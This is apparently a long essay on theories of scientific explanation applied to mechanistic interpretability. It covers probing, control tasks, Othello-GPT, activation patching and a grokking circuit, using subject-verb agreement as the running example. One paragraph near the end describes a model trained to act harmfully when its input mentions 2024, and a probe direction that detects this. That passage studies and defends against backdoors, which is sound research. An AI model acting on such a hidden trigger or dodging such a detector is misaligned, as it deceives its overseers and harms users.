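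Kitcher deals with the flagpole by comparing argument patterns. We can explain a pole's height by how somebody made it, and the same pattern gives the sizes of objects that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would need an extra pattern and yield no extra facts. Barnes (1992) replies that unification by its nature cannot account for the direction of explanation. This objection is hard to escape for planetary motion, because Newton's laws let us calculate next year's position of Mars from this year's, and this year's from next year's. The backward calculation uses as few patterns and covers the same facts, but Mars's future position doesn't explain its present one.

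A unifying explanation of subject-verb agreement would give one account that covers "The keys to the cabinet", "The key to the cabinets", subjects ten words away from their verbs, and verbs other than "be". The model's outputs could suggest such an account. To support it from inside the model, a researcher would have to show that the same parts produce agreement in all these cases. If one set of parts handled "is" and "are" and an unrelated set handled "walks" and "walk", the rule "agree with the head of the subject" would still unify the outputs, but it would not describe a single process in the model.

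### Intervention

A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, it is no part of the explanation of the storm. A fall in air pressure produces both. Statistics alone cannot establish this. The philosopher Wesley Salmon once proposed that facts explain by making a statistical difference, so that C is relevant to why something of kind A has property B if

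P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The barometer passes this simple test. It fails a stricter one, since someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. But the same probabilities would result if barometers lowered the air pressure and so brought on storms:

barometer ← air pressure → storm
barometer → air pressure → storm

Pushing the needle down by hand distinguishes the two, because no storm follows.

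*Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) makes such tests central to explanation. On this account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if something else had been different, using a relationship that continues to hold under at least some interventions. The length of a flagpole's shadow therefore does not explain the pole's height, because lengthening the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole unchanged, whereas a longer pole does cast a longer shadow. Nor do the pills explain why John Jones does not get pregnant, since he would not get pregnant without them either. The account also admits explanations that cite no law, such as "My knee hit the desk, and that tipped over the inkwell", an example critics had raised against Hempel. The relationship can have exceptions, as does Mendel's rule that each of two gene variants has an even chance of ending up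 in a sperm or egg cell, which biologists still use to explain. GPT-2's uneven performance on agreement therefore does not rule out an explanation of this kind.

In "The keys to the cabinet are", a probe may read "plural" from the activations at "cabinet" even if those activations don't affect the verb. "Keys" could have left a readable trace there and raised the probability of "are" by another route, just as a drop in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm. Replacing the activations tests whether they affect the verb. One successful swap is weak evidence, because under Woodward's account, the range over which the relationship holds also matters. The researcher would want to try other nouns, other layers, and changes between singular and plural in both directions.

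Backups are a hard case for this view. Suppose the lights in a hospital ward run on mains power, and a generator starts if the mains fail. Cutting the mains then makes no difference to the lights, although the mains were powering them. The usual answer is to hold everything else fixed, which here means keeping the generator off while cutting the mains. This requires knowing about the generator. A researcher who disables one part of a network and sees no change in the output "are" may not know whether that part was idle or another part took over.

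### Mechanisms

An intervention can show that a switch controls a lamp without showing how. In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms in terms that much of biology and neuroscience now uses. In Millière and Buckner's summary, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part can do, how the parts affect one another, and how their organisation gives rise to the phenomenon. For a mechanical clock, one can identify these by opening the case and looking.

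The difficulty in explaining something is deciding what to leave out. A cue that strikes a billiard ball passes on momentum and usually some blue chalk, but only the momentum explains where the ball goes. Every layer of a transformer runs on every input, so almost every part is involved in the computation, whether or not it helps explain the output. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanations rely on interventions to find out which parts matter. They must also choose where to stop, since a part can have a mechanism of its own. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity at one level and the opening and closing of membrane channels at another.

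A mechanistic account of "are" would identify the attention heads that carry number information away from "keys", the activations that hold it at "cabinet", and the components that use it to raise the probability of the plural verb. To confirm the account, a researcher would have to intervene on each part and on the connections between them. For instance, if the researcher freezes the heads that supposedly carry the number information, changing that information at "keys" should no longer affect the verb. This is the most demanding of the accounts so far, and it would also have to explain the deductive account's law about plural subjects.

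### Phenomenal and explanatory models

Scientists usually explain phenomena with models, such as equations, diagrams and simulations. In a 2006 article, Craver called a model *phenomenal* if it reproduces a phenomenon without capturing what produces it, as Ptolemy's epicycles do for the motion of the planets. He called a model *explanatory* if it identifies the entities, activities and organisation responsible for the phenomenon.

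In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver turned this contrast into a requirement called the model-to-mechanism-mapping constraint. As Suzuki and Sugawara report it, some or all of a model's variables and dependencies must correspond to the components, activities, organisation and causal structure of the real system. (Other philosophers have since proposed a more relaxed version.) On the weakest reading of "some or all", a model would pass even if only one of its fifty variables corresponded to anything real, so it seems best to treat explanatory power as a matter of degree and to ask which variables have a counterpart.

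What counts as the model also matters. Suppose a researcher claims that a network first works out the number of the subject and then picks a verb to match. This description is the model, and the network is the real system. The variable "number of the subject" must correspond to some activation, and changing that activation must change the verb as the description predicts. If the aim is to explain why English speakers say "are", the network itself becomes the model, and its parts need counterparts in people. Likewise, if a biologist uses a network to model antibodies, its parts need counterparts in antibodies. So a researcher could give a complete mechanistic explanation of a network that is itself only a phenomenal model of English speakers.

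### Understanding

None of the accounts so far requires that anyone grasp the explanation, which many philosophers think is an omission. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call explanations vehicles for understanding and hold that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. They connect understanding to compression. For example, a long list of a pendulum's positions can be reduced to one equation and a starting position, which someone can use to reproduce the list and extend it. But compression isn't enough for understanding, because a zip file is also shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

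Requiring understanding is risky because people often feel they understand when they don't. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss biologists who attributed the behaviour of living things to a "vital force". The phrase sounds illuminating, but the biologists had no laws about how the force acts and no way to test for it. Hempel and Oppenheim also describe a town after months of heavy bombing. We can easily see why its people's morale would collapse, and just as easily why they would become defiant, so we can't use this kind of insight to predict which will happen. A label such as "the subject-number feature" may similarly make readers who know some grammar feel they understand why a model wrote "are", even if nobody has checked what the feature does.

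A better sign of understanding is what a person can do with the account. Someone who has grasped how a model arrives at "are" should be able to predict, before running it, which new sentences it will get wrong and which changes to its activations will make it write "is". Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation depends on which concepts its users already have and what they want to do with it, so a guarantee of safety may need more precision than a rough attempt to steer the model. Which true explanation is best therefore depends on who is using it, but whether an explanation is true does not.

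### Where philosophers place interpretability

Most philosophers who have written about mechanistic interpretability think it aims at mechanisms and is aptly named. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the strictest definition, under which an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation covers only the network that assigns probabilities, not the larger software system that chooses words, calls other programs or combines several models. If a network gives "is" a probability of 3 per cent and the system happens to draw it, the network's mechanism explains the 3 per cent but not why the system drew that word. An "ontic" explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions. A "causal-mechanistic" explanation follows the process step by step from input to output without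 gaps. This excludes explanations by correlation (ice cream sales closely follow the temperature), by purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") and by general law (linguists' appeal to laws of universal grammar). An explanation is "falsifiable" if some possible observation would refute it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make a bolder claim, that networks which generalise to new data already contain explanations for researchers to extract. They call these "ur-explanations", meaning idealised accounts of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. This gives them a standard for judging an explanation. It is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match too:

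sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from a given set

Here xᵢ is the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ is what the explanation implies they should be. On BLiMP's agreement sentences, for instance, the rules "agree with the leftmost noun" and "agree with the head of the subject" are equally consistent with a perfect score, but their intermediate steps can differ.

The distinction is useful, but "contain explanations" seems a loose way to put the claim. A clock contains gears, but a watchmaker gives the explanation of how it tells the time. Similarly, a network contains causes, and someone still has to select the relevant ones and describe them. The formula can't do this alone, because an exact copy of the network would match every activation and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress, and they concede that some networks may have only memorised answers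 or collected faulty rules of thumb. They say their programme also depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand all or most of what matters in such a system. They don't argue for it, and they leave others to prove or refute it.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, focus more on how researchers reach an explanation. They argue that sufficiently complex networks are best studied like organisms. Programmers specify the number of layers and the training procedure, but nobody designs the internal organisation that produces the network's behaviour, which develops during training. Biologists study such systems by decomposition (dividing what the system does into smaller functions), localisation (assigning each function to a part) and recomposition (reconstructing the system from what they have learned).

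The main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the first five layers, the researchers generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, then sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed. Some neurons seemed to detect curves. The researchers traced these neurons' connections back towards the input and found that early filters combine into lines and lines into curves. To test whether the neurons instead recognised a number of particular curved objects, they used artificial images and found that colour and fill made no difference. Finally, one of them used the description of the circuit to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. A few sentences are enough to describe the original circuit, which has about 50,000 weights.

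Kästner and Crook consider the rebuilding a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed. That seems fair. A comparable test of why a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" would be to write a small agreement mechanism into a network by hand and check that it makes the trained model's mistakes as well as its correct choices. Success with curves is weak evidence that this would work, though, because a curve is visible in the image, while no word in the phrase is marked as the subject.

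Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), describes the same strategy of decomposition, localisation and recomposition, and adds cases from language modelling to those from image recognition. Rabiza concludes that looking for mechanisms can uncover things that older explanation techniques miss. Kästner and Crook illustrate this with the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture doesn't explain why the model relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the error and predicts others like it.

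Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field is looking for mechanisms, but they object to two assumptions they find in it. One is that studying behaviour is a separate and inferior activity. Behaviour supplies the phenomena that need explaining, and patterns of error limit which mechanisms are plausible. For instance, at one stage in training, models make the verb agree with the nearest noun, and any account of their inner workings at that stage has to fit this pattern.

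The other assumption is that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Depending on the settings, these produce fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, and nothing in the method determines which set is right. Researchers often treat this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither way of dividing the animal is the only correct one. They recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

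This conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks. "Number information moves from 'keys' to 'cabinet'" and a detailed account that names every attention head involved can both be true of the same computation, just as a cell biologist and an anatomist can both be right. No pluralist should accept two accounts that predict different results from the same intervention, since at least one must be wrong. The purpose of causal abstraction is to check a coarse account against a detailed network in this way.

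Language-model research also includes explanations that do not concern the parts of a trained network. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, classifies the field's explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to the much-studied phenomena of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input, and grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data begins to handle new cases much later in training. Such axes help separate different questions about the same behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement. Someone who asks why a model writes "are" may want to know what happens in the fraction of a second before the word appears, how months of training produced a model that does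 this, or what explanation holds for transformers in general. A circuit found in a single trained model explains only what happens just before the word appears.

### Explanations without causes

Some good explanations do not appear to cite causes. For example, Norvig's formula for the Supreme Court justices' handshakes explains why nine justices make 36 of them, and filming the meeting and tracing the causes of each handshake would not improve on that explanation. Language-model research has similar cases. A transformer with no layers cannot use "keys" to choose "are" because its architecture has no means of moving information between words. No setting of the weights would change this, so experiments on the trained weights would not improve the explanation. If explanations of this kind are legitimate, causal accounts of explanation are at best incomplete. Woodward and Ross (2025), in *Notes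 to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, grant that a better theory of causation would then give us only part of a theory of explanation.

Defenders of Woodward's approach can reply that these explanations still show what would have been different. With ten justices there would have been 45 handshakes, and with an attention layer information could have moved. On this view, what matters is answering such "what if" questions, and intervening on a cause is the most common way to answer them. But the flagpole problem returns. If there had been 45 handshakes, there would have been ten justices, yet the number of handshakes doesn't explain the number of justices. In the shadow case, causation determined which fact explained the other, so a theory that doesn't require causation needs another way to determine this.

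Ayonrinde and Jaburi can keep their definition despite the objection, because it identifies one kind of research and they do not claim that other kinds are useless. Mathematical explanations also tend to describe what a whole class of models can or cannot do, and many mechanisms may be consistent with those limits. Researchers have to measure the activations and intervene on them to learn which mechanism training produced.

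## What probes read out of a model's activations

Researchers train probes to read properties out of a model's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence was plural, because nobody can tell this by looking at the numbers. Neuroscientists use the same method to work out from brain activity what a person is looking at. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many linguistic properties that probes could recover. Much of the research since then has examined what researchers can conclude from those successes.

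### Training a probe for grammatical number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activation at "cabinet", the last word of "The keys to the cabinet", contains the number of the subject. The usual procedure, as Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes it, would go like this:

1. Collect many such fragments and label each one "singular" or "plural" according to its subject.
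2. Run the model on each fragment without changing its weights, and save the activation h at the last word in one chosen layer.
3. Train the probe on most of these pairs of activations and labels.
4. Test it on the fragments left out of training.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

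Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The probe outputs "plural" when w·h + b is above zero. Training sets only w and b, so the probe can succeed only if a flat boundary already separates the activations for singular subjects from those for plural subjects.

The choice of fragments matters too. If the last noun always differed in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets", a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the last noun's number and reversing it. If all four combinations of singular and plural are equally common, this does no better than guessing. The researcher would also want to probe an untrained copy of the model, to see how much of the score is due to what the model learned.

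### Recovering a whole syntax tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a whole dependency tree rather than a single property. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are", "keys" links to "are", "to" links to "keys", and "cabinet" links to "to". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "keys" is at distance 1 from the verb and "cabinet" is at distance 3, even though "cabinet" is right next to the verb in the sentence. Given all these distances, one can rebuild the tree by joining the words at distance 1.

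Hewitt and Manning asked whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. Activations contain much besides syntax, so the probe first applies a linear transformation B, which can pick out the relevant part:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

This is the ordinary squared distance between the activations of words i and j after the transformation. Training finds a single B for all sentences that minimizes the average gap between this distance and the true tree distance. To test the result, Hewitt and Manning linked the words of new sentences along the shortest predicted distances and counted how many links matched trees drawn by human annotators.

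They tested ELMo, which consists of LSTMs, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. For comparison, they used several baselines that should not contain syntax trees.

| What supplied the distances | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors without any context | 26.8 |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7 |
| Untrained LSTM on top of the word vectors | 59.8 |
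| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained LSTM is the most useful comparison because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but has learned nothing about how words combine. ELMo beats it by 17 points, so training must have made trees much easier to recover. The trees can also be recovered from relatively few dimensions. The activations of ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024, but accuracy stopped improving once B was allowed to keep 64 or 128. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this method, with 64 dimensions.

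Distances leave out some of what a grammar describes. The distance from "keys" to "are" is the same as from "are" to "keys", so it doesn't show which word depends on which. To recover that direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances were designed to capture only the presence of a link, not its type or direction. For example, they would not separate a verb's subject from its object, a distinction that English agreement depends on.

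In a companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt tried the probe on four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject close to the verb, although it got some other links wrong. This largely held even when the verb had the wrong form. But BERT receives the whole sentence at once, including the verb, so this does not show how a model would choose between "is" and "are". Hewitt cautions that a probe can test only the "proxy question" of whether a model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract, rather than whether the model has learned syntax.

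### When the probe has learned the task

A model computes its activations from the input sentence, which determines whether the subject is plural. If the activations preserve the sentence's words, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn to identify this, regardless of what the model has learned about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this problem is. Their linguistic task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a randomly chosen tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. No model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

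selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe identified 97.2 per cent of the parts of speech and 71.2 per cent of the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on parts of speech (97.3 per cent) but much better on the random tags (92.8), so its selectivity was only 4.5. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3).

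A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy even from the untrained network's activations, less than a point below its score on ELMo's first layer. Most words usually have the same part of speech, so identifying the word helps a great deal. The probe scored 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, barely better than on the untrained network, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on word identity in the second layer and more on something ELMo had learned.

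Hewitt and Liang also found that the more powerful probe often tagged "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had tagged it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the more powerful probe detected a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combined them itself.

Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a randomly initialised model. The score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and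 selectivity cannot cleanly separate the two. Selectivity still seems useful as a warning sign, because a probe with selectivity near zero tells us very little about the model. High selectivity is weaker evidence in the model's favour.

Some researchers accept powerful probes, because a model may store a property in a complicated form that a linear probe would miss. Others make simplicity part of the measurement. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal to measure how simply a probe can extract a property, as well as whether it can.

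### When the model doesn't use the information

Even if the activations contain the subject's number, it may have no effect on the verb. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested this with models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the models on data in which a property such as the verb's tense or the subject's number did not help with the judgement. Probes could still recover the property. Much of that information came from the models' initial word vectors, so it would have been there whether or not the task required it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

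A model can also contain the information a task requires and still get the answer wrong. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to supply missing suffixes in Basque, where verbs agree with more than their subjects. Probes could often recover the information required for the right suffix even when the network predicted the wrong one. However, these probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

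Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a more direct test in 2021, which they called amnesic probing. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. To remove what a linear probe detects, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights w:

h_new = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w

For instance, if h is (4, 3) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 7 and w·w is 2, so subtracting 3.5 from each number in h gives (0.5, −0.5). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, so it can't be used to distinguish singular from plural. A new probe might still detect the property along another direction, so the procedure is to train another probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat this several times.

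Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions. Some properties that probes recovered easily mattered little. This is good evidence against ranking properties by probe accuracy, but a single removal can overstate or understate a property's importance. If performance drops, the procedure may have damaged other information along with its target. If nothing changes, the model may have used a second copy of the information. In another experiment the same year, Mycal Tucker and colleagues used probes to alter activations. This changed models' behaviour in the expected direction, but not reliably across models and probes.

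### Three conditions for representation

Researchers often report a successful probe by saying that the model "represents" number. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions that such a claim should meet. Applied to the activations at one point in a model, they are roughly these:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
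- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can carry the wrong value, and the model then behaves as if that value were true.

The third condition, that a representation can be mistaken, is the least familiar. A map can show a bridge that isn't there and mislead someone who follows it, whereas the rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age but are not about anything and cannot be mistaken. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, similarly hold that what an internal state represents depends on its causes and effects within a working system. They warn that looser standards could lead to too many claims about representation.

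*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) is a good test case for the conditions because it went further than most probing studies of the time. The researchers trained probes to recover the subject's number from the internal states of an LSTM language model as it processed a sentence word by word. The probes succeeded, which meets the first condition. When the model chose the wrong verb, the probes also helped show where in the sentence the number information had become corrupted. That looks like misrepresentation, although a correlation between a corrupted state and a wrong verb doesn't prove that the state caused the error.

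To test the second condition, they nudged the model's states, as it processed difficult sentences, towards values from which the probe would give the right answer. The model's accuracy on the verb rose considerably, so the states that the probe identified do affect the verb. The strictest test of misrepresentation would be to nudge the states the other way in easy sentences. If the model then wrote "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", as it would after a singular subject, the third condition would also be met.

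### A model that plays Othello

The clearest early test of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in records of games, each of which listed only the squares played, in order. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After it was trained on millions of randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about once in 10,000 cases.

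The model could have learned surface patterns in lists of moves, or it could have been tracking the board. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of about 20 per cent. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer, compared with roughly 25 per cent on an untrained copy of the model. Taken alone, this result has the weakness that Hewitt and Liang identified, because the moves played so far determine the board and a hidden-layer probe may be computing part of it.

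So the researchers picked a disc, adjusted the activations until the probe gave the opposite colour for that square, and let the model continue. Its predictions largely matched the legal moves on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the model could not have been recalling similar games from its training data. The experiment seems to meet all three of Harding's conditions. The activations carried information about the board, the model's predictions depended on that information, and when the researchers put in a false board, the model predicted moves for that board instead of the actual game.

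Many researchers expect networks to encode properties as directions in the space of activations, so the linear probe's failure on Othello looked like a counterexample. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that the model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, whereas the probe had been trained to classify discs as black or white. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right about 99 per cent of the time in the later layers.

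A little algebra explains why the first probe failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when

m × t = +1

A linear probe given only m and t would compute a·m + b·t + c and classify a disc as black if the result was positive. Discs are black when m and t are both +1 or both −1. The results in these two cases must be positive, and they add up to 2c, so c must be positive. Discs are white in the other two cases, where the results must be negative but also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, no such probe exists. A hidden layer, however, can easily compute the product m·t, which is +1 for black discs and −1 for white ones.

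This settles the narrow dispute in favour of a linear code, and it made interventions simpler, because adding or subtracting a direction was enough to change a disc's owner. But it weakens the evidence from failed probes in general, because the model had encoded the board all along in terms that the first researchers hadn't thought of. A failed probe for "subject" or "plural" could likewise mean that a language model divides up sentences differently from linguists.

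### What recent work concludes

More recent studies are cautious about probing on its own. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models whose activations yield better syntax trees are also better at grammar. The team, which included Manning, a co-inventor of the structural probe, trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. They also measured how often each model gave the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair the higher probability. One pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates".

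The probes' scores barely predicted how well models did on grammar tests. For subject-verb agreement, structural probe scores accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between models, and models with better scores did, if anything, slightly worse. The only significant correlation was for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust that result because the scores of a control probe, trained only on similarities between words, correlated just as well with another grammar test.

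They also tested individual sentences of four difficult types, two of them about agreement. They checked whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one from "guests" to "donate", and whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the four types, the two results matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models.

This result has at least two possible explanations. The trees may be present in the activations but play little part in choosing the verb. Or BLiMP may not require them, since Kodner and colleagues found that a model could get all of BLiMP's agreement pairs right by matching the verb to the leftmost noun. The models' agreement scores were also within roughly ten points of one another, which left little variation for any probe to predict. The study therefore shows that a high probe score can't replace testing what a model does, but it doesn't show that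 models ignore syntactic structure.

Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervention. They want every study to report control tasks and to use the simplest probe that works. They also advise against concluding from a failed probe that a property is absent. Hu and colleagues add that an intervention may show that some information matters without showing how the model uses it.

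A probe can be useful as a detector without explaining anything. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to behave normally when its input mentioned 2023 and harmfully when it mentioned 2024. The researchers computed the difference between the model's average activations after "yes" and after "no" in answer to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated harmful from normal cases almost perfectly. It can be used as an alarm without knowing why it works, at least as long as future cases resemble the ones tested.

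### Which accounts of explanation a probe satisfies

Suppose a probe recovers the subject's number from the activation at "cabinet" with near-perfect accuracy and high selectivity. On Hempel's account, one could treat "a positive sum means a plural subject" as a statistical law and derive from the activation that the subject was plural. But the subject affects the activation, so this derivation runs in the wrong direction, like deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow. It also leaves out the verb, which is what we wanted to explain. The result counts for a little more on Kitcher's account if the same probe, without further training, also works for other verbs and longer sentences. That would suggest that the model encodes number the same way throughout, but not that a single process uses it.

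By Woodward's standard, the probe's result explains no more than a barometer reading does, because nobody has changed the activation to see whether the verb changes. Once researchers intervene along the direction the probe found, as they did with the LSTM and the Othello model, they can say how the output depends on the activation, which explains the output in Woodward's sense.

On the mechanistic account, a probe helps with localisation by suggesting where in the network the variable "number of the subject" might have a counterpart. The Othello experiments confirmed such a counterpart for each square of the board. They did not show which attention heads and feedforward networks compute the board from the list of moves, or how later layers get from the board to the legal moves, and a mechanistic explanation needs both.

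## Which parts of a model produce a behaviour

Researchers look for the attention heads and feedforward networks that produce a behaviour by disabling them, or replacing their activations with those from a different input, and measuring how the output changes.

### Ablation and activation patching

The fragments "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ by only one word, so any difference between a model's predictions for them must come from that word. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same pair in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*.

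Before a transformer computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. Subtracting one logit from another gives the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

logit(are) − logit(is) = ln(P(are) / P(is))

As an invented example, suppose a model's score for "are" is 3.0 higher than its score for "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", which makes "are" about 20 times as probable, and 2.0 lower after "The key to the cabinet".

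To ablate a part, researchers replace its output with something uninformative and let the rest of the computation continue. Suppose ablating attention head A in the "keys" fragment cuts the difference from 3.0 to 0.5, while ablating head B cuts it only to 2.9. The large difference in favour of "are" apparently depends on A. But this doesn't show that A carries the subject's number, because A might do something required for predicting any verb.

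Activation patching is more specific, because it changes only what differs between the two fragments. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. Here they would be:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" and record the logit difference, −2.0.
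3. Run it on "The key to the cabinet" again, but replace head A's output with the saved one. Suppose the difference is now 1.0.

The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

(1.0 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 0.6

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole preference for "are". If patching head B moves the difference only to −1.9, its effect is 0.02. Repeating the third run for every head shows where information about "keys" affects the verb.

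To ablate a head, researchers must choose what to replace its output with. Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output. Many researchers instead use the head's average output over similar sentences, which keeps what the sentences have in common and removes what varies between them.

### A network that adds on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete accounts of a trained network. The network adds numbers as on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. It is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its feedforward layer. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but it began to answer the others correctly only after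 about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
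sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. A single value of k would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For the sum 100 + 20 with k = 14, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, 7. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five had equal weight, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score about 1.4.

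Some of the evidence comes from the weights. The lists of numbers that represent the inputs 0 to 112 vary in waves of just six frequencies, five of which matter later in the model. The weights that connect neurons to logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues combined the neurons' activations according to these patterns, the cosines and sines of w(a + b) that the identities require explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the results.

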